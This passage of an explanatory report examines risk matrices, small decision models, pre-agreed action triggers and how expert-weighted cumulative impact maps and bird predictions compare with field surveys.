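The panel in the bottom row agrees most closely but has the least accurate average, even though each of its experts is as good as those in the top row. Averaging removes the errors that differ between experts but not the ones they share. A manager who used the spread to measure uncertainty would therefore be most confident in the least accurate of the three averages.

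Experts can share errors because they trained together, use the same computer model or read the same few studies. Discussion can add to these errors because it can spread one person's mistake as easily as good evidence. Giving more weight to frequently cited experts does not solve the problem, and Colson and Cooke report that such weights can produce badly calibrated combinations.

Agreement is more informative when experts reach it separately and from different evidence. If one biologist uses camera surveys to predict that a seabed habitat will decline, and another predicts the same from the age of sponges caught in nets, an error in the surveys would affect only the first prediction. Before treating agreement as support for a rating, organisers should therefore compare the reasons the experts wrote down ahead of the discussion. If most of the experts relied on one study, checking that study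 will improve the rating more than asking ten more experts who have read it.

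## From ratings to a decision, with and without an explicit decision model

To decide what to do about experts' ratings, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. They place each risk in a cell, and the cell's number or colour sets the risk's priority. National and military standards have encouraged this practice, but Cox (2008) wrote in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had rigorously tested whether it improves decisions.

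### Multiplying grades

Suppose a matrix has five equal bands for probability, from 0 to 1, and five for severity, from 0 to 100. The bands are numbered 1 to 5, and a risk's score is its probability band times its severity band.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Bands | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 39 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 15.2 |
| B | 0.21 | 41 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 8.6 |

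B has the higher score, but A's expected loss is almost 80% larger. The score uses only the band numbers, so it doesn't reflect that A is near the top of both its bands and B is near the bottom of both.

The numbering causes a separate problem, because ordinal grades have no fixed distance between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that the numbers are only labels, so multiplying probability by severity gives a product with no clear meaning. Someone could just as well number the five bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps the same order. Under the usual numbering, a risk in the lowest probability band and the highest severity band scores 1 × 5 = 5, less than a risk in bands 2 and 3, which scores 6. Under the doubling numbers, the first risk scores 16 and the second scores 8, so their ranking reverses although neither risk has changed.

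Krisper repeats an example in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency grade. The first would be graded negligible in severity and rated a medium risk, while the second would be rated a high risk. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

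In some matrices, each band covers values ten times larger than the band before. Adding the band numbers is then a fair approximation to multiplying the values, because exponents add when powers of ten are multiplied (10² × 10³ = 10⁵). The result is still coarse, since two risks in the same cell can differ almost tenfold in both probability and severity, and so almost a hundredfold in their product.

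### Cox's results

Cox estimates that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Two users may also give the same risk opposite ratings, because grading an uncertain consequence takes judgement. The categories alone cannot determine how to divide a safety budget, which also depends on what each measure costs and how much risk it removes.

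Cox also worked out how a matrix must be coloured to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof plainly. The proof starts from the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell should have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell. A red cell can therefore never share an edge with a green one. Risks A and B, for example, lie in neighbouring cells, and if A's cell were green and B's were red, the matrix would rank them backwards. This can happen at any shared edge. A curve of equal expected loss slopes down across the edge, so part of the green cell is above the curve and part of the red cell is below it.

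Red cells are also impossible in the lowest row and column, because those cells contain risks very close to zero. Cox further requires that a small increase in probability and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red, and that risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as a grid allows. With equal bands and three colours, only one colouring of a 3×3 matrix meets all the requirements. In that colouring, the lowest row and column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A 4×4 matrix also has only one such colouring, and Krisper reports that a 5×5 matrix has two.

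This colouring is awkward for rare disasters. In the 3×3 matrix, every risk with a probability below a third is green, however severe. A 30% chance of the worst possible loss, 100, is green, with an expected loss of 30, while a 34% chance of a loss of 34 is yellow, with an expected loss of under 12. Matrix designers may therefore have good reasons to colour severe risks red, but doing so loses the consistency Cox asked for. According to *Risk management*, an article from the oil industry's *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, most of the published papers it examined used inconsistent colours, and some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

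Cox finds that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A 2×2 matrix that splits both scales at 0.5 rates a risk low if both values are below 0.5, and medium if only one is. Every low risk has a frequency and severity between 0.25 and 0.5, so their product, which measures the size of the risk, is at least 0.125. Every medium risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its product is less than 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair of risks in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

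Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still ranked all the medium risks above all the low ones. The largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest. The matrix produced a wrong ranking only when they added invented infections based on a curve they had fitted to the data. They conclude that the problem is real but was limited in practice. Their test was small, and their severity values, from 10 to 100,000, were themselves judgements.

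### The case for keeping the matrix

People can fill in a matrix during a meeting with little effort. The UK Ministry of Defence (*Safety Risk Matrices*) values the method because it quickly shows the most significant issues, so that attention goes where it will do most good. Talbot (2018), who defends the method, says it promotes robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, provided that they inform decisions rather than determine them.

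The discussion may well be valuable, but it doesn't require multiplying grades. A group can use the same grid, label its axes with actual probabilities and losses, and argue about where each risk belongs. If its members then write down a probability and a loss for each risk, they can compare expected losses directly.

The labels on a risk matrix matter when it goes to people who were not at the meeting. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, some of whom saw a matrix of flood risks while others read a short paragraph. The matrix was not always better than the text. Each band of likelihood in the matrix was five times the one before, and people understood the matrix better when the bands were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than when they were labelled 1 to 5.

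### How the scoring changes the ranking

*Ecological risk assessments to guide decision-making* (Piet, 2017) shows how much a risk assessment can depend on the numbers assigned to experts' grades. Experts had graded the effects of 17 sectors, such as fishing and shipping, on European seas. They graded each "impact chain", a combination of a sector, a pressure it causes and a part of the ecosystem, for how widespread, frequent and severe the effect was.

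Piet kept the experts' grades and changed only the scores attached to them. One set of scores was evenly spaced, so a "low" degree of impact counted a third as much as an "acute" one. The other set was weighted to reflect what the grades meant, and "low" counted a hundredth as much as "acute".

| Sector | Rank with evenly spaced scores | Rank with weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 13 | 1 |
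| Shipping | 14 | 2 |
| Aquaculture | 1 | 5 |
| Land-based industry | 2 | 6 |

These ranks come from averaging the scores of each sector's chains. Adding the scores instead changed the order of the sectors little under weighted scores, but it greatly changed the order of the habitats and species at risk. Deep-sea fish ranked first by average but ninth by total, and shallow seabed sediment had the highest total. The sediment had 126 chains and the deep-sea fish only 21. Extra chains are usually minor, so they raise a total but lower an average.

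Whether scores were averaged or added also affected what managers would do. Fishing was the first priority either way. The next priorities were protecting marine mammals from ships and seabirds from wind farms when scores were averaged, and action on synthetic chemicals and litter when they were added. Piet warns that when scores are added, merging a sector with others can make it look more important, and splitting it up can make it look less important.

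Piet prefers the weighted scores, partly because they put fishing first, which agrees with the scientific literature. This is a reasonable but weak test, because it works only where the literature already shows which sector does most harm, and there the score adds little. A safer check is to calculate the ranking in several defensible ways and act first on the risks that stay near the top. In Piet's study, this would have supported action on fishing under both ways of combining the weighted scores, but not under the evenly spaced scores.

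### Building a small decision model

Even a perfect ranking of risks does not determine which action to take. An explicit decision model does this by combining the options, consequences, probabilities and values with a rule for choosing.

In the seabed fishery example, the manager first lists the options. So far there have been two, leaving the fishery open and closing it. Suppose a skipper suggests a third, requiring lighter nets.

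The next step is to set out the consequences. As before, closing the fishery costs $4 million, and leaving it open puts at risk a $10 million habitat that has a 0.3 chance of being in decline. Lighter nets would cost $1 million in lost catch, and the experts think the nets would save 60% of the habitat if it is declining.

| Option | Lost catch ($ million) | Share of habitat lost if it is declining | Expected cost ($ million) |
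|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 0 | 100% | 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Require lighter nets | 1 | 40% | 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 |
| Close | 4 | 0% | 4.0 |

If the rule is to choose the lowest expected cost, the manager should require lighter nets. This new option saves $0.8 million compared with leaving the fishery open, without any new data. A manager who instead refused to accept more than a 10% chance of losing any of the habitat would have to close the fishery.

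The manager should then check how far each input can change before a different option becomes cheapest. If p is the probability of decline, the three costs are 10p, 1 + 4p and 4. Lighter nets are cheapest when p is between about 0.17 and 0.75. With p at 0.3, they are cheapest if the habitat is worth between $5.6 million and $25 million, and they are better than leaving the fishery open if they save more than a third of a declining habitat. The manager should examine that last threshold most closely if nobody has tried the nets on this kind of seabed.

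A model like this can give a false sense of precision, and a manager who wants a particular answer can choose a value for the habitat that produces it. But the value is written down, so others can dispute it. It would be much harder to find in a matrix, where the colours depend on somebody's unstated view of what matters.

### When ratings are enough

Writing out a decision model takes time, and some decisions don't need one. Ratings may be enough when every plausible rating leads to the same action. Suppose the manager can only open or close the fishery, and ten experts give probabilities of decline from 0.05 to 0.2. If closing is the better choice only above 0.4, the manager should open the fishery however the ratings are combined.

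This reasoning fails if the list of options is incomplete or the plausible range is too narrow, as it often is when experts are overconfident. Once lighter nets are available, for example, the answer changes at 0.17, inside the experts' range. The manager also needs at least a rough idea of the threshold, so part of a model is still necessary.

A manager can also do without a model when one option is best on every criterion. If a new net catches more fish, costs less and does less damage than the old one, nobody has to decide how much damage is worth how much fish. Ordinal grades can support this kind of choice because it depends only on order. The choice may still be wrong if a criterion was left out, for example if the new net also catches turtles. Equal grades can hide a difference too, since two nets may both have "low" damage although one does three times as much as the other. If an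 option seems better in every way, it helps to ask why the fleet isn't already using it.

Sometimes the task is only to decide what to look at first. If a team can survey 10 of 100 seabed sites each year and the ratings are wrong, a declining site waits longer for its turn. That may be tolerable, unless the site is deteriorating too fast to last until then. The more common failure is that the money runs out after two years, and the other 80 sites are never surveyed because of a rough ranking. The team could guard against this by choosing one or two sites each year at random from those with low ratings, but it would take several years to learn much. Even if ten such sites all turned out healthy, as many as a quarter of the other low-rated sites could still be declining.

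Ratings can also justify an action that is cheap and reversible, such as asking boats to avoid a small patch of sponges for one season, because little is lost if the experts are wrong. But 40 such measures at $100,000 each would cost as much as closing the fishery. Temporary rules can become permanent because nobody has the job of ending them. The action may also have effects that are harder to reverse than the action itself, since boats that avoid one patch will fish somewhere else, perhaps over older and slower-growing sponges.

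### Expert judgement or a fixed rule

When none of these conditions holds, many decision-makers still prefer to read all the ratings and form an overall view. Psychologists call this holistic or clinical judgement, and have spent decades comparing it with fixed rules for combining the same information.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used records of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Staff had rated how well the students were doing some years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings. A formula based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, with weights fitted to past students, reached 0.38 when tested on other students. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48.

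The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee. Only 23 of the students had committee ratings on a comparable scale, and the committee had already rejected the applicants it liked least, which probably makes its judgement look weaker than it was. But a larger body of research supports the same conclusion. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They found that mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

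Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did. Kuncel (2013) similarly concludes from earlier reviews that people collect information effectively but combine it less well. A formula therefore still depends on experts. Harford (2026) writes in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that some expertise is already "smuggled into the choice of variables".

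Equal weights are useful when data are scarce. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases for each variable before they predict better than equal ones. He also suggests using equal weights where nobody can measure the outcome, provided that experts know whether each variable raises or lowers it. People scoring a new risk are often in this position. However, this suggestion goes beyond the evidence, because nobody can check whether the rule works without measuring outcomes.

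One can accept Dawes's sums and still reject the arithmetic of risk matrices, because Dawes and others compared the sums with outcomes in many similar cases and claimed only that a higher sum predicts a better outcome. A score of 6 in a matrix usually hasn't been tested this way, yet people treat it as if it measured the size of a loss. However, adding lets a good value make up for a bad one. This may be acceptable when choosing students, but a ship with an excellent crew and a hole in its hull should not get an average safety score. A rule for risks may therefore need vetoes as well as weights.

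The main defence of judgement is that rules miss rare, decisive facts. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started much of this research, imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. If the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows this can predict better than the formula. A rule for the fishery based on fishing effort and sponge cover would miss a disease that divers found last week.

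The reply is correct, but it supports overriding the rule only when such facts are decisive. Suppose a rule makes the right yes-or-no choice in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides it in ten. If the expert picks those ten no better than at random, the overrides will on average correct two mistakes and create eight. They improve the result only if the rule was wrong in more than half the cases the expert picked. An organisation can let experts override a rule, but it should have them write down the decisive fact each time and later count how many overrides were right.

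### Triggers agreed in advance

A decision-maker can also choose the response before the evidence arrives by setting an action trigger, which is a commitment to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. The trigger should define the condition, the action, who must take it, the deadline, and the source of funding. Agreement is often easier at this stage because nobody yet knows who will have to pay.

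With monitoring data, a measurement can trigger action. Suppose camera surveys find about 30% sponge cover in healthy habitats and 20% in declining ones, with a typical error of 5 percentage points that follows a bell curve. Bayes' rule updates the experts' 0.3 probability of decline for any reading, and the decision model then gives the action with the lowest expected cost.

| Sponge cover in the survey | Probability of decline | Cheapest action |
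|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.05 | Leave open |
| 24% | 0.39 | Require lighter nets |
| 18% | 0.88 | Close |

The two triggers are about 27% and 20%, the points at which the action changes. Following them would lower the expected cost from 2.2 to about 1.7, excluding the cost of the survey. Without the calculation, an agency might have chosen a trigger merely because it seemed alarming. If it closed the fishery only when cover fell below 15%, it would leave the fishery open in 84% of cases where the habitat was declining.

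Triggers also produce false alarms, and more of them when surveys are repeated. A healthy habitat would give a reading below 27% in about one survey in four, and at least once in five independent surveys about 80% of the time. The chance of at least one reading below 20% in those five surveys would be about 11%. It makes sense to give the cheap action the more sensitive trigger. The agency can reduce both false-alarm rates by combining each year's reading with earlier ones before it acts.

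Without monitoring data, the trigger can be an event that people would notice anyway, such as the arrival of an invasive species or of boats with heavier gear. It can also be a date. For example, lighter nets could become compulsory in March 2028 unless a survey has shown by then that the habitat is healthy. A deadline like this gives the fishing industry a reason to want the survey, which it would have reason to prevent if only bad results could trigger the change.

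A trigger can also be based on expert ratings. For example, the agency might agree to close the fishery if the panel's combined probability of decline rises above 0.75. The capability thresholds that some AI developers have adopted are also triggers, and a developer can use tests, ratings or both to judge whether a model has reached one. If the trigger is a rating, experts who know the threshold may adjust their answers to get the decision they prefer. To reduce this risk, the organisers can deposit the trigger with an outside body before the elicitation and publish it afterwards, along with each expert's individual answers.

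The person who must act may still refuse, or may move the trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Sometimes they will have a good reason, because a trigger, like any fixed rule, can miss a decisive fact. The agreement can let them depart from the trigger, but only with a published reason, a new deadline and someone else's approval.

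## Environmental assessments: expert scores compared with field data

Environmental agencies often use expert scores for places that nobody has surveyed. Researchers have later checked some of these scores against field measurements, for human impact on the sea and for birds on replanted farmland, but such comparisons are rare and mostly small. Surveys also have gaps and errors, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the experts were wrong.

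### How cumulative impact maps work

Cumulative impact mapping is probably the largest use of expert scores in marine assessment. It estimates the combined effect of many human activities on each small square of sea. Benjamin Halpern and colleagues developed the method in 2008, and researchers have since used it in hundreds of studies, according to Stockbridge (2022), a doctoral thesis that tested the method on South Australian seagrass.

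Analysts divide the sea into cells. For every cell they record which ecosystems are present and how intense each pressure is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest intensity anywhere on the map. Experts give each pair of pressure and ecosystem a vulnerability weight, which expresses how badly that pressure harms that ecosystem. The impact score for a cell is

I = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢ × Eⱼ × μᵢⱼ

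where Dᵢ is the intensity of pressure i, Eⱼ is 1 if ecosystem j is present and 0 if it is not, and μᵢⱼ is the experts' weight. In an invented cell that contains seagrass and bare sand, with weights from 0 to 4, the calculation might look like this:

| Pressure | Intensity | Weight for seagrass | Weight for sand | Impact on seagrass | Impact on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient run-off | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
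| Trawling | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Warming | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The cell scores 3.8 + 1.8 = 5.6. In some maps, this is divided by the number of ecosystems, which gives 2.8, so that a cell does not score higher just because it contains more kinds of habitat. The seagrass and the sand face the same pressures, and the seagrass scores more than twice as high only because of the experts' weights.

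The intensities usually come from records, such as counts of ships or tonnes of fish caught, but analysts must choose a scale for them. Many take logarithms so that a few extreme cells do not dominate the scale. If the busiest cell has 1,000 ships and another has 10, the quieter cell gets an intensity of log(11)/log(1001), or about 0.35. Without logarithms it would get 0.01. Neither figure is based on evidence about how much harm 10 ships do compared with 1,000.

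In *Spatial and temporal changes in cumulative human impacts on the world's ocean*, Halpern, Frazier and colleagues (2015) mapped 19 pressures on 20 ecosystems and found that impact had risen over five years in nearly 66% of the ocean. For this comparison, they used 12 of the pressures and kept the habitats and the experts' weights the same, so any change in the score came from the pressures. The 66% is therefore the share of the ocean where total pressure rose, with each pressure weighted by how much experts think it matters, and is not based on measurements of ecosystem decline.

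Halpern and colleagues call the score a prediction of condition rather than a measurement. They add that comparisons in two earlier studies, a global assessment and one of the Baltic Sea, suggest it describes actual condition "reasonably well". Both comparisons used few places.

### Sixteen coral regions and nine Baltic basins

The global comparison covered 16 regions with coral reefs. Researchers fitted a straight line relating each region's average impact score to an estimate of its reefs' condition, and used the line to convert scores into categories. Micheli, Halpern and colleagues (2013), in *Cumulative Human Impacts on Mediterranean and Black Sea Marine Ecosystems*, applied the same category cut-offs to the Mediterranean, where a score above 15.52 counted as "very high" impact. They say that nobody had checked whether cut-offs from tropical coasts suit Mediterranean habitats or the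 deep sea, and call such field checks a top priority.

They placed 60% to 99% of the coastal waters of EU member states in the categories from medium-high to very high. For these waters, they added data on four coastal pressures, such as erosion and engineering works, that were missing from their map of the whole basin. This raised the scores in most places, but the cut-offs between categories stayed the same. A stretch of coast could therefore move into a worse category because analysts knew more about it, even if the sea had not changed.

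In *Baltic Sea biodiversity status relates to cumulative human pressures*, Andersen, Halpern and colleagues compared the average impact score for each of nine sub-basins with a grade of the sub-basin's biodiversity. As far as they knew, theirs was the first study to compare the scores with measured condition across a whole sea. The scores drew on 52 maps of pressures and 14 of species and habitats. An expert panel set the weights by considering how strongly each pressure affects an ecosystem, how well the ecosystem resists it and how long recovery takes.

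The biodiversity grade came mainly from measurements. For each indicator, assessors compare the observed value with a reference value for a pristine sea, and decide how large a deviation they will accept. If the water in a pristine basin would be clear to a depth of 10 m and the assessors accept a deviation of 25%, the target is 7.5 m. An observed depth of 6 m then scores 6/7.5 = 0.8. A score of 1 marks the boundary between "good" and "moderate", so this basin falls short of "good" on clarity. The assessors average such scores within four groups of indicators, then average the four results.

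Basins with higher impact scores had worse biodiversity, with a correlation of −0.70. A simpler index, which added up the pressures without accounting for the ecosystems present, had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.77. Both results were statistically significant. With only nine basins, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.95 to −0.22, so the true relationship could be very strong or quite weak. Andersen and colleagues also compared the basins by rank, which prevents a few extreme values from dominating. The correlations weakened to −0.63 for pressures and −0.45 for impacts, and neither was significant.

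Part of the match may also arise because both measures include nutrients. Nutrient inputs were among the main pressures in the index, and nutrient concentrations counted towards the biodiversity grade, in the same group of indicators as water clarity. A basin that receives a lot of nutrients would therefore tend to do badly on both measures even if its animals and plants were unaffected. Repeating the comparison without the nutrient indicators in the grade would show how much this overlap contributes to the match.

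In the Baltic comparison, the experts' detailed weights did not appear to improve the prediction. The simpler index, which used each pressure's average weight, fitted slightly better than the impact score, which used a separate weight for every pair of pressure and ecosystem. Andersen and colleagues suggest that this is because little is known about how vulnerable each habitat is. Nine basins are too few to show that the simpler index is really better.

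### Asking experts for best, likely and worst scores

An impact map normally uses one weight for each pair of pressure and ecosystem, which hides how unsure the experts were. Jones, Doubleday and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing expert uncertainty in spatial cumulative impact assessments*, tried to include that uncertainty. They studied Spencer Gulf, a large inlet in South Australia that supports shipping, fishing and fish farms. In 81 online surveys, experts scored the effects of 32 threats on eight ecosystems from 0 to 8, giving a best-case, a most likely and a worst-case score for each pair.

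Jones and colleagues calculated the map three times, once with each set of scores. They looked for cells that stayed among the 20% most affected, or the 20% least affected, in all three versions. If the choice of scores did not change the order of the cells, each group would cover 20% of the area.

| | Always among the most affected | Always among the least affected |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 19.3% | 16.9% |
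| Seabed and shore | 13.3% | 6.8% |

For the seabed and shore, about two-thirds of the cells in the worst-affected fifth were the same from one map to another, compared with only about a third in the least-affected fifth. A manager could therefore use this map with some confidence to find places that need attention, but with less confidence to find untouched seabed for a new reserve.

When Jones and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in different ways, the scores of the eight ecosystems changed substantially, but their order stayed broadly the same, with a few changing places. An earlier method had assumed the same large error for every weight, up to half the maximum score in either direction. Using the experts' own ranges gave a narrower spread of results, which Jones and colleagues consider an advantage.

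Narrower results are better only if the experts' ranges are wide enough to contain the truth. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have been overconfident, and that nobody can test this without knowing the correct scores. In the studies described earlier where the truth was known, 80% ranges contained it less than 70% of the time. Even if the correct scores were known, a best and a worst case would be hard to check unless each expert had stated how likely the truth was to lie between them, which would take little effort to ask.

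The survey could not cover habitats that nobody had mapped. Jones and colleagues identified ten seabed ecosystems in the gulf but left out sponge gardens, native shellfish beds and rhodolith beds, which are made of loose, chalky seaweed. The limited data suggest that all three are small and may be particularly vulnerable. On the map, each of these places has the score of the dominant habitat in its cell.

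### Video surveys of seagrass

Stockbridge tested the Spencer Gulf map by filming the seabed at 31 seagrass sites, each 500 m square, in the northern part of the gulf. At each site, a boat towed cameras along ten lines, 1 m above the bottom. The survey produced 24,394 usable images, each covering about one square metre. Stockbridge used them to calculate three published measures of seagrass condition. The simplest was the percentage of seabed covered by seagrass, and the other two also included features such as patchiness and the mix of species.

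If the map were accurate, seagrass should be in worse condition where the impact score is higher. Of the three measures of seagrass condition, one showed no relationship with the score, and the other two showed a statistically significant but very weak one. The model's predicted seagrass cover differed by at most about 5 percentage points between the lowest and highest impact scores in the survey. The typical error in predicting the cover in an image was 30 percentage points, so the score was almost useless for judging the condition of a particular patch.

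The 24,394 images in the Spencer Gulf survey come from 31 sites. Each site covers only about four cells of the map, and images from the same site resemble each other, so the survey is closer to 31 observations than to 24,394. A simple comparison of 31 sites has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true strength is about 0.5 or more. For the same chance with the nine Baltic basins, the correlation would have to be about 0.8 or more. The Spencer Gulf survey makes a close relationship unlikely there, but it could have missed a modest one.

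Errors in the field data weaken correlations too. Suppose the true correlation between impact and condition is 0.7, but half the variation in measured condition is noise. The observed correlation would be about 0.7 × √0.5, or 0.5. If half the variation in the impact scores were also noise, it would fall to 0.35. Stockbridge had no measurements of shoot density or plant chemistry, which other researchers have used to assess seagrass health. But all three measures gave similar results, and South Australia's environment agency uses seagrass cover in its own monitoring.

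The Baltic and Spencer Gulf results can both be right because they concern different scales. Averaging over a whole basin smooths out local differences in depth, sediment and currents, which affect seagrass whatever people do. Impact scores might therefore distinguish more damaged from less damaged large areas of sea and still fail to identify the damaged bays within them. Such scores would be enough for dividing a national budget between regions, but not for deciding where to allow a new harbour.

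### Why a sum of impacts can be wrong

The formula assumes that the effects of different pressures add up. Suppose run-off and trawling would each destroy 40% of a seagrass meadow. Adding them gives a loss of 80%, but if trawling destroyed 40% of what the run-off had left, the loss would be 64%. Stockbridge cites a review of experiments in which more than 45% of the interactions between pressures on seagrass were not additive. One pressure can also protect against another. Sediment from run-off may shade the seabed from harmful ultraviolet light, so cleaning up the water could expose the plants to it.

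*Incorporating stressor interactions* adapts the additive model to deal with this by combining maps of each pressure's intensity with experimental results on how the pressures interact, again for seagrass in South Australia. This should help where such experiments exist. But 32 threats form 496 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations, and researchers are unlikely to test most of them.

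The formula also assumes that twice the pressure does twice the harm. A seagrass meadow may tolerate murky water until it gets too little light to grow, and then disappear quickly. The score therefore overstates the damage when murkiness is below that threshold and understates it just above. Each cell must also be given a single intensity and a single main habitat, although seagrass grows in patches and pollution varies within a few hundred metres.

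Timing may be another reason for the mismatch. The map shows present pressures, but the present condition of the seagrass also depends on what happened decades ago. A bay that lost its seagrass meadow to a factory may still be bare years after the factory closed. A threat score might therefore predict changes in seagrass meadows better than it predicts their current condition. In a conference presentation, *Cumulative threat assessment predicts the recovery and loss of an endangered population*, Rees, Knott and colleagues (2022) reported that a cumulative threat score predicted where an endangered seagrass population recovered and declined. They too observed that few studies had found strong correlations between impact scores and the condition of ecosystems.

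### Replacing expert weights with measured effects

Another way to improve the maps is to replace the experts' weights with results from field studies and experiments. In *Assessing cumulative impacts of human-induced pressures on reef and sandbank habitats*, Vaher, Kotta and colleagues (2022) did this for Estonian waters with a planning tool called PlanWise4Blue. They collected studies that compared places with and without a pressure, or the same place before and after it. From each comparison they calculated an effect size, where 1 means no change in the area of habitat, 0.5 means half is lost, and 2 means it doubles.

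| Pressure on reefs | Number of observations | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round goby (an invasive fish) | 13 | 0.38 | 0.001 to 0.999 |
| Wind farms | 57 | 0.80 | below 0.001 to 5 |
| Nutrient input | 86 | 0.90 | 0.029 to 5 |

Only the goby had a statistically significant effect on reefs. The effects of nutrients ranged from destroying almost all the habitat in one comparison to increasing it fivefold in another. A single expert weight for nutrients would have hidden this range from readers of the map.

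The reliability of measured weights depends on the studies behind them. The tool predicts that the goby and an invasive mud crab together harm reefs less than the goby alone, but this prediction is based on only three observations. Some pairs of pressure and habitat had only one. Because few studies of wind farms came from the Baltic, Vaher and colleagues also used data from elsewhere, such as the North Sea, which required judging whether the seabeds were similar enough.

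Experts could still be useful where there are few studies. They could start from the measured range, explain which studies best match the local conditions, and give their own range. Readers could then see how much of the published weight came from measurements. Where there are 86 observations, experts should have a good reason to depart from them.

### Birds on replanted farmland

Impact scores have no natural unit, so a survey can test only whether they rise as condition falls. Predictions about which species live at a site are easier to check. Bennett, Haslem and colleagues (2023), in *How expert are 'experts'?*, asked eight experienced ornithologists which birds surveyors would find at 20 farm sites in western Victoria, Australia, where landholders had planted trees and shrubs. The experts received a map of each site and details such as its size, age and number of tree species. They judged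 how likely surveyors were to detect each of more than 100 species known from the district. Other ornithologists had surveyed the sites.

*We rely on expert predictions to guide conservation*, an article in The Conversation, reports that one expert considered an average of 15 bird species likely at each site and another 45, while the surveys recorded an average of 19. Counting "likely" species is a rough test, because 30 species with a 60% chance each would result in only 18 of them being seen on average. But this cannot explain why experts with the same information gave such different answers. The researchers think some experts knew the region's birds less well and some had less experience of replanted sites.

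Many of the experts' errors were in the same direction. They overestimated common farmland birds such as the galah and the magpie-lark, and larger birds of open country such as the laughing kookaburra. They underestimated small woodland birds such as the brown thornbill and the superb fairy-wren. People see galahs all over farmland, but galahs range widely and are often elsewhere when a surveyor visits a particular site.

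Some of this apparent error may come from the surveys. A kookaburra that uses a site once a week will be absent from most visits, but an expert could reasonably count it as part of the site's bird life. However, the experts had to predict what the surveys would detect, and someone who knew how widely kookaburras range could have allowed for it. This explanation is also weaker for the small woodland birds, because surveyors recorded them more often than the experts expected.

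The bias matters because it affects estimates for the birds that replanting is meant to help. Woodland birds have declined across the farmland of southern Australia, and a manager who relied on these experts might conclude that planting trees does little for these birds and spend the money elsewhere. An error of the same size in the number of galahs would hardly affect that decision.

Combining the eight experts' judgements improved the predictions. Species to which they gave a higher average likelihood tended to occur at more sites. The combined predictions were much better than a random selection of species, but they still differed significantly from the birds that surveyors found. A random selection is easy to beat, and a harder test would compare the predictions with a ranking of species by how often surveyors had recorded them in the wider district, which requires no knowledge of the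 sites. If the experts could not do better than that ranking, their knowledge of replanted land would have added nothing to the predictions.

### When the raters answer different questions

Government agencies also ask park staff to rate how well their own reserves are managed. Cook, Carter and Hockings (2014), in *Measuring the accuracy of management effectiveness evaluations of protected areas*, found that the wording of the questions can add so much error that comparisons of ratings between reserves are unreliable. Suppose staff have to rate whether weed control is "adequate". One manager may compare it with what the budget allows, and another with what the native plants need. The first reserve could then get the better rating despite having more weeds. Cook and colleagues recommend stating in each question the standard staff should use.

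An agency can still learn from such ratings if the same person applies the same standard every year, because a fall from "good" to "fair" would mean that something had changed at that reserve. Ranking 50 reserves by their managers' answers is much harder to defend. The managers may know their own reserves well, but Cook, Wardell-Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *How accurate is the local ecological knowledge of protected area practitioners?*, noted that researchers generally knew little about how accurate such knowledge was.

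Better wording does not fully solve the problem when there is no agreed measure of the thing being rated. Roughly, an ecosystem has collapsed when it has lost its defining features and will not recover without help. A surveyor can count the trees in a patch of woodland, but experts have to judge whether the patch is still viable. *Evaluating models of expert judgment to inform assessment of ecosystem viability* compares individual experts' ratings with those from a model of their average opinion. Where the two differed, the model had mostly rated a patch viable and the individual had not. In most of these patches, livestock had grazed or people had cut down the mature trees.

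The average model makes assessments more consistent, but it can hide important disagreement. If six experts give a patch an 80% chance of being viable and four give it 30%, the average is 60%, and a map with a 50% cut-off will show the patch as viable. Governments often want to restore woodland on grazed and cleared land that farmers want to keep farming. An agency that publishes only the average may be surprised when four of its ten experts object. Field data could settle the argument by showing which patches recover, but this would take many years.

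### Which errors recur

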